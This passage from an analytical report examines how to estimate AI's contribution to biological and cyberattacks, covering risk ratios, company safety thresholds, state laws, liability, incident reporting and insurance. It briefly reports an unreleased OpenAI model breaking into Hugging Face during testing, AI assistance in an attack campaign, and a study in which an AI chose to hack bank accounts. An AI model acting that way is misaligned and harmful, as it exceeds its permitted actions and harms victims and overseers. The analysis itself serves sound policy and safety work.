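A simpler invented example shows how much this assumption matters. If 100,000 people are capable of an attack, each has a one-in-ten-million chance of trying in a given year, and a fifth of attempts succeed, the annual risk is 0.2%. If AI raises the number of capable people to a million and the newcomers are just as likely to try, the risk is 2%. If the newcomers are a tenth as likely to try, it is 0.38%.

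Bergen's evidence suggests that most terrorists have little reason to choose biology, because they tend to prefer simple methods that work. In 2016, a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, about ten times as many as died from the anthrax letters, which the FBI attributed to one of the country's leading specialists. But if a biological attack became easier, some people who now dismiss the idea might attempt it. Righetti allows for this by doubling the rate at which non-specialists try.

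#### Why practical skill limits it, and for how long

Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by practice and find it hard to put into words. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared viruses to fine clocks in The New York Times and asked whether a do-it-yourselfer could take apart a Swiss watch and put it back together. On this view, a novice could get all the published instructions from a chatbot and still be unable to carry them out.

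One counterargument is that better models can teach some of this skill or make it unnecessary. Anterola and colleagues point to software that plans gene-editing experiments for non-specialists, and to AI systems that guide people through laboratory work using smart glasses and robots. Anthropic says its own assessments show that Claude Fable 5, released a year after the models in the laboratory trial, could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable anywhere else, so it restricts the model's answers about biology.

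No system that Anterola and colleagues cite has taken anyone through the whole process of making and using a weapon. They conclude that the practical barriers still hold but are eroding, so an analyst should put a date on any estimate that relies on them. The barriers may also be weaker than a list of difficult steps suggests, because an attacker can complete some steps in more than one way.

### Too little evidence for a numerical threshold

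Anterola and colleagues tried to calculate how much biological risk a model could add before it should trigger stronger safeguards. They used the same product of attempts, success and harm that is used for cyberattacks, and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number. Each term has at least some observed data for cyberattacks, but for sophisticated biological attacks the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed a complete success, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can refine their estimates, but they cannot check them against a record of attacks.

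Tests of models don't make up for the lack of cases. Several models have reached the top of the scale on written questions about planning, so a higher score would no longer mean much. Anthropic's trials with experts come closer to measuring the full process, but other researchers cannot repeat them. In those trials, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it, and people with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the ratios came without confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance.

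Anterola and colleagues say that a usable threshold would need expert estimates of how much AI affects each stage, especially the physical stages that now stop most people. Several companies would also have to accept a test that covers the whole process and that models have not already mastered.

Righetti's numbers are consistent with this conclusion because they serve a different purpose. A 90% range of 0.15% to 13% can show that a danger deserves attention and which assumptions matter most, but it is far too wide for an auditor who has to decide whether a company has crossed a threshold.

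### Whether there was an attack at all

Investigators of an outbreak may have to work out whether it was natural, accidental or deliberate before they can ask about AI, whereas investigators of a computer break-in usually know that somebody attacked. Health officials in Oregon at first blamed the 1984 outbreak on restaurant workers, and investigators found the real cause only about a year later, after Rajneesh publicly accused former aides. Righetti's examples of accidents include a 1979 anthrax leak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and, possibly, the 1977 flu pandemic. Bergen notes that the origin of COVID-19 remains in dispute. Anthropic warns that a deliberate release of chikungunya, a virus that already circulates naturally, would be hard to tell from an ordinary outbreak.

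Doubt about the origin carries straight into the estimate of AI's part:

Chance that the outbreak needed AI = chance it was deliberate × chance AI was necessary to the attack + chance it was accidental × chance AI was necessary to the accident

The second term covers cases such as a laboratory leak from a risky experiment that a scientist could not have planned without AI. Suppose AI would have been necessary for half of deliberate outbreaks and a tenth of accidental ones.

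| Deliberate | Accidental | Natural | Chance that the outbreak needed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 80% | 4% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 18% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The assumptions about AI are the same in every row. An analyst who reports 50% without adding "if this was an attack" could therefore overstate AI's contribution more than tenfold.

The same doubt affects both forecasts and counts. Both surveys covered "human-caused" outbreaks, and the later one explicitly included accidents, so its estimates are not for terrorism alone. If investigators recognise only half of all deliberate outbreaks, three years without a known attack are compatible with a rate of up to two attacks a year instead of one.

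Analysts can also reason in a circle. Suppose outbreaks that look like the one under investigation arise naturally 0.18 times a year and deliberately 0.02 times a year. The chance that this one was deliberate is 10%. An analyst who already believes that AI has doubled the rate of attacks would put the chance at 0.04/0.22, or 18%. If the analyst then cites the outbreak as evidence that attacks have become more common, they have counted their belief about AI twice. To avoid this, investigators should first judge the origin from the genetic data, the earliest cases and any laboratory records, using a rate of attacks that assumes no effect from AI.

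## How such estimates are used in thresholds, liability and incident reporting

An estimate that is too uncertain for one decision can be good enough for another. A company choosing between two safeguards may only need to know which prevents more harm, while a court hearing one victim's claim has to decide whether the attack would probably have failed without AI. The decisions also depend on different quantities, so a figure calculated for one can mislead in another.

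### Company thresholds

The leading AI companies publish thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) differ in who the model would be helping and what that help is compared with.

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | Compared with |
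|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Attackers with low to medium resources | No generative AI |
| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | Not specified | No generative AI |
| OpenAI, known biological and chemical threats ("High") | Novices with a basic technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, cyberattacks ("High" and "Critical") | Not specified | Not specified |
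| Anthropic, existing types of chemical and biological weapon | People with a basic technical background | Not specified |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | A well-funded team | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

Each baseline calls for a different control group. To test a model against OpenAI's biological threshold, researchers would have to limit the control group to the tools of 2021, which is difficult now that search engines answer questions with AI. For Anthropic's threshold on new weapons, the control group could use chatbots from 2023. If a team's chance of success were 2% with the tools of 2021, 4% with the best models of 2023 and 12% with a new model, the risk ratio would be 6 against the 2021 baseline and 3 against the 2023 baseline. None of the three companies says how large the ratio has to be. For instance, OpenAI's biological threshold requires "meaningful"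 assistance, and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold requires "sufficient uplift".

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, so the company can apply them without estimating P0. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. Astra reached it because it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Google DeepMind's threshold instead depends on how much harm the model would add. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. This might happen if the model automated attacks that criminals already carried out by hand just as often.

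OpenAI considers the counterfactual when it decides which dangers to track. A danger qualifies only if it is "net new", meaning that the same attacker could not cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools such as those available in 2021. Later tests leave out the counterfactual. This makes them faster, which matters when a company has to choose safeguards before a release, but a model that crosses the threshold may add a lot of harm or very little.

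These policies change often. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework, which was updated in April 2025 but mostly dates from December 2023. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using its existing categories to classify Astra. Anthropic once listed cyberattacks as a danger but had not yet set a threshold for them, and it dropped the category in February 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues.

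#### A second baseline for the release decision

Google DeepMind measures its thresholds against a world without generative AI, but can use another baseline when deciding whether to release a model. Under its framework, the extra risk from a release is "likely low" if other public models are as capable and have few safeguards. In the earlier example of the crew attacking a logistics firm, the risk ratio was 5 compared with having no generative AI but only 1.1 compared with losing one model. A model could therefore cross the threshold because of the first figure and still be released because of the second. This can be reasonable for a single release, as long as the company publishes both figures.

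OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but it sets more conditions. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

### Material contribution in state law

Two US state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set a much lower threshold for harm than some companies do. Anterola and colleagues summarise both laws as covering risks of "materially contributing" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 counts damage from a single incident. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A computer worm that caused $5 billion in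 damage could therefore meet the legal test for damage but fall far short of OpenAI's definition.

The phrase "materially contributing" could be read in at least three ways. The strictest reading requires that the harm would not have happened without the model. This would produce odd results when attackers could have used either of two models, because neither would count as contributing even if the attack needed one of them. The loosest reading counts any use of the model, even translating a single email. The most workable reading, between these two, requires that the model noticeably raised the chance of the harm or made it worse. Applying it takes some estimate of P0, but AI doesn't have to have been necessary.

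The Binance theft shows how much the choice could matter. The hackers took $6.3 billion, well over the financial limit. In the earlier calculation with invented inputs, they had a 58% chance of succeeding without Binance's AI tool, so the tool was probably not necessary. It could still have contributed materially on the middle reading. (The law has other conditions too, which the theft might not meet.)

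SB 53 also uses a counterfactual by excluding risks from information that people can get in much the same form from public sources other than AI models. The exclusion applies when a model repeats a textbook, but not when it breaks into a network itself.

Both laws concern future risks, so a developer has to estimate how likely its model is to contribute to a disaster, rather than prove what would have happened in a past attack. An estimate to the nearest factor of ten may be enough if the risk is clearly high or clearly negligible. Risks in between require a judgement that outsiders will find hard to check, especially when companies rely on their private tests.

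### Liability for a particular attack

A victim who sues usually has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct ("but-for" causation). The usual standard of proof in a civil case is "more likely than not", or a probability above 50%. The court therefore needs to know only whether the probability of necessity is above 50%.

The counterfactual depends on what the defendant did wrong. If a victim claims that an AI company should have blocked an attacker's account, the counterfactual is what the attacker would have done once blocked, which may include switching to a rival's model. For the crew in the logistics example, assuming that AI never hinders an attack, the probability of necessity would be about 10% for the one model and 80% for all generative AI, but the victim can't sue generative AI as a whole. A court might reject the defense that a competitor would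 have sold the attacker similar help, since every competitor could make the same argument.

#### The rule that the risk must double

If AI never hinders an attack and there is no confounding, the probability of necessity passes 50% when the risk ratio passes 2. US courts have used this rule in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, an appeals court held in 1995 that families who blamed the drug Bendectin for birth defects had to show it more than doubled the risk.

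The rule is convenient because researchers can estimate a risk ratio from groups of people. But a ratio above 2 is reliable only if the comparison behind it is sound. In the break-in example, a victim of an AI-assisted attack would have won the case with the original ratio of 3 but lost it with the ratio of 1.36, which corrects for the attackers' skill.

A victim's claim can be true even when the risk ratio is below 2. In Greenland and Robins's radiation example, the soldiers had a risk ratio of 1.33 (24/18), so none of them would win under the rule, even if the radiation had brought forward all 24 cases of leukaemia.

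The rule also leaves out facts about the individual case, such as whether the victim had an unpatched server. Attack logs may be better evidence than any ratio.

Even when the ratio is right, the rule can make a defendant pay too much or too little overall. Suppose one AI company is responsible for the AI used in all 60 successful attacks in the break-in example, and AI never hinders an attack. With a ratio of 3, AI was necessary to 40 of the attacks, but all 60 victims could show a 67% probability that it was necessary to theirs and recover their full losses. With a ratio of 1.9, AI was necessary to about 28, and no victim would recover anything. Awarding each victim a share of the loss equal to the probability of necessity would avoid this jump at a ratio of 2. It would also pay some victims whose attackers would have succeeded without AI, and pay the others less than their full loss.

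#### What climate lawsuits offer as a precedent

Climate litigation raises the same question of whether evidence about a group can settle a claim about one person. In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people sued the federal government over harm from climate change. Lloyd and Shepherd report that one expert witness, the climate scientist Kevin Trenberth, argued that warming had worsened permafrost thaw and wildfires around one plaintiff's home in Fairbanks, Alaska. The government's expert, John Weyant, replied that climate models could not link warming to particular injuries, because local factors such as forest management also mattered.

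Lloyd and Shepherd side with Trenberth. They consider it ordinary deduction to apply a general finding to one case, like concluding that an apple taken unseen from a basket of red apples is red. This works well for the permafrost, since its link to warming is direct. It is less convincing for the wildfires, for which the IPCC reported an increase in likelihood with only medium confidence. If only two thirds of the apples are red, the one taken is only probably red. Most evidence about AI's effect on attacks likewise supports only a probable conclusion about a single case. The courts dismissed *Juliana* on other grounds and never ruled on this reasoning.

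Cities and states have also sued fossil fuel companies. *Applying Attribution* (Kysar and Soparkar, 2023), a guide for judges, separates the question of whether people have warmed the climate from the questions of which emitters are responsible and whether warming caused a given event. It cites a study that traced nearly two thirds of the carbon dioxide emitted since the 1750s to 90 producers of fossil fuels and cement. By early 2023, most of the newer suits had not reached questions of causation because of disputes over which courts should hear them.

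A victim of an AI-assisted attack would find it easier to identify the company involved, because its logs may show exactly which model the attacker used, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide can't be traced to whoever sold the fuel. Dividing responsibility would be harder. Each company's emissions add to the total warming, so it makes some sense to divide responsibility for warming by emissions. The contributions of AI models don't add up this way when an attacker could have used one in place of another. Dividing responsibility by how much attackers used each model would be a choice about fairness, which a counterfactual estimate can't settle.

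#### How people assign causes

Judges and jurors may not base their decisions on how likely the harm would have been without the AI. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave people in the UK and the US short stories in which a user and an AI system helped hack bank accounts. Participants rated how much each had caused the theft, from 0 to 100, and how likely the theft would have been without each one's contribution.

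| What the user and the AI did | Causal rating, user | Causal rating, AI |
|---|---|---|
| User told the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 |
| User told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |

In the first row, which is closest to ordinary criminal use, participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI and much more to blame (87 against 47). Yet their ratings of how likely the theft would have been without the user and without the AI did not differ significantly. Their judgements of cause therefore depended on more than whether the theft would have happened anyway, and Carro and Lagnado suggest that they also depended on who had acted freely and on purpose.

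When the story included the AI's developer, participants rated the developer as highly causal and the user as less causal, but their ratings of the AI didn't fall. Mentioning the developer doesn't change what would have happened without the user, so the user's probability of necessity would have stayed the same. These were brief fictional cases, whereas jurors would hear evidence and a judge's instructions. Still, lawyers who present an estimate of P0 should expect to explain why it matters.

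### What companies have to report

Better incident data would improve every estimate discussed here, but current reporting laws will supply little of it. Mengesha and colleagues compare the main ones:

| | Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "high-risk" systems, once those rules apply | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents, to national authorities |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Providers only | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office |
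| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027 | A handful of leading developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model |

None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports, and the EU's reports go to different bodies that have no duty to combine them. An estimate also needs data on attacks that failed and attacks that didn't use AI. AI companies never see most of these attacks, so police forces, insurers and victims would have to supply the data.

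Limiting reports to catastrophes leaves almost nothing to analyse. In the earlier example of large losses, AI raised the number of attacks costing over $1 million to 15 a year and doubled the loss from each. Attacks costing over $1 billion would then happen 15 × 2/1,000 = 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. A duty to report every attack costing over $1 million would produce 15 reports a year.

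The trigger for a report matters as much as the size limit. If companies have to report only the attacks to which they think their model contributed, they will judge causation before anyone else sees the evidence. It would be better to require a report whenever the harm passes a certain size, and to record AI use as one of the facts.

The EU also requires providers to monitor their systems after release, but Mengesha and colleagues note that neither the Act nor its code of practice specifies how to analyse the data. Regulators could use existing law to ask that the analysis include a comparison with and without AI.

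### Insurance and the choice of safeguards

An insurer pricing a cyberattack policy mainly needs the total expected loss, including any that AI adds, because the policy normally pays out regardless of which tools the criminals used. If a client has a 2% chance each year of a break-in costing $500,000, the expected annual loss is $10,000 whether AI accounts for a tenth of it or half.

AI's effect matters more for next year's price. If the risk ratio is 3 and the share of attempts using AI rises from 40% to 60% while the number of attempts stays the same, successful attacks rise by 22% (2.2/1.8 − 1) and the expected loss rises to about $12,200. Excluding losses "caused by AI" would be harder, because the insurer would have to establish the probability of necessity for each claim.

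A safeguard should be judged by the harm it would prevent after some attackers have switched to other tools. Suppose attackers' use of a model adds between $5 million and $50 million a year in harm, and a filter would prevent 30–50% of that, or between $1.5 million and $25 million. If the filter costs $1 million a year, it is worth having anywhere in that range, but if it costs $5 million, the company needs a better estimate to decide.

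### Who gains from a high or low figure

If attackers could easily switch between three companies' models, each company could truthfully report that its own model accounts for 10% of the risk, even if the three together account for 80%. Each could then cite its low figure as an excuse. A company that publishes an estimate for its own model should publish the combined estimate next to it.

Some companies benefit from a high estimate of AI's contribution to an attack. Security firms can sell more protection against a frightening new threat, and a company that was breached through a basic flaw it had ignored may prefer to blame advanced AI. An AI developer facing a lawsuit benefits from a low estimate, but the same developer may want a high one to show customers how capable its model is, or to persuade lawmakers to restrict a rival's open models. Readers therefore can't correct for self-interest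 by adjusting every company's estimates in the same direction.

The companies with the most to gain or lose also hold the best data. Anthropic is the only source for the estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of GTG-1002's tactical work, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs. Anthropic says it aims to have independent experts review its reports on its models' risks. Similar reviewers could examine the records of major attacks in confidence and publish their own estimate of P0. They would also need to see failed requests and unsuccessful attacks, because a company could otherwise influence the result by choosing what to show them.

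### Publishing a rough range or none at all

The main argument for publishing a rough range is that regulators have to choose how strict to be even without an estimate, and will then rely on an unstated guess that nobody can criticise. A range of 10% to 60% is wide, but it contradicts both the claim that AI made no difference and the claim that it was behind every attack. Publishing the range also lets other researchers find which assumption affects it most.

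The argument for not giving an estimate is that readers tend to drop the range and keep a single number. Statistics are also easily misreported, as when headlines turned Verizon's 31% of breaches into a figure for AI. An invented probability can also influence later experts, who may then appear to confirm it.

Mengesha and colleagues' rule is to abstain from giving an estimate when the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100. This is a useful safeguard for counts of incidents, but it works badly for attributable fractions. A range of 1% to 99% would pass because it covers a factor of only 99, although it rules out almost nothing. Righetti's range of 0.15% to 13% for the annual risk of a biological attack would also pass, and it is too wide for an auditor to use.

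A better test is whether the range rules out an answer that would change the decision. Analysts should publish the range if it does; otherwise, they should say that it doesn't and name the missing data, as Mengesha and colleagues did for attacks on financial firms. The same estimate can pass this test for one user and fail it for another. A range of 20% to 70% for the probability of necessity cannot decide a lawsuit, but it might be enough to justify a cheap safeguard.

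### What a published estimate should state

At a minimum, a published estimate should give:

- the quantity, such as the share of all successful attacks or the probability that AI was necessary to one attack
- the kind of attack, attacker and target, the place and the period
- what the counterfactual takes away, what attackers could use instead, and whether defenders keep their AI
- P1 and P0 separately, with the evidence for each
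- a range, and which sources of uncertainty it leaves out
- how investigators established whether attackers used AI
- the result under at least one other reasonable counterfactual or assumption
- who made the estimate, who paid for it, who controlled the data, and which AI models it covers

For the break-in example, such a statement could be short: "Generative AI accounted for about 18% of the 90 successful break-ins at companies in this country last year (95% interval: −12% to 39%). AI-assisted attempts succeeded 15% of the time, and we estimate, based on attackers of similar skill who did not use AI, that 11% would have succeeded without it. The interval reflects chance only. We assume that without AI, attackers would have made the same number of attempts, and that defenders would still have used AI. If the AI users were also more likely to hold stolen passwords, AI's share could be close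 to zero. We have not estimated the effect of removing any single model." The statement would also cover how AI use was identified, who funded the work and who supplied the records.
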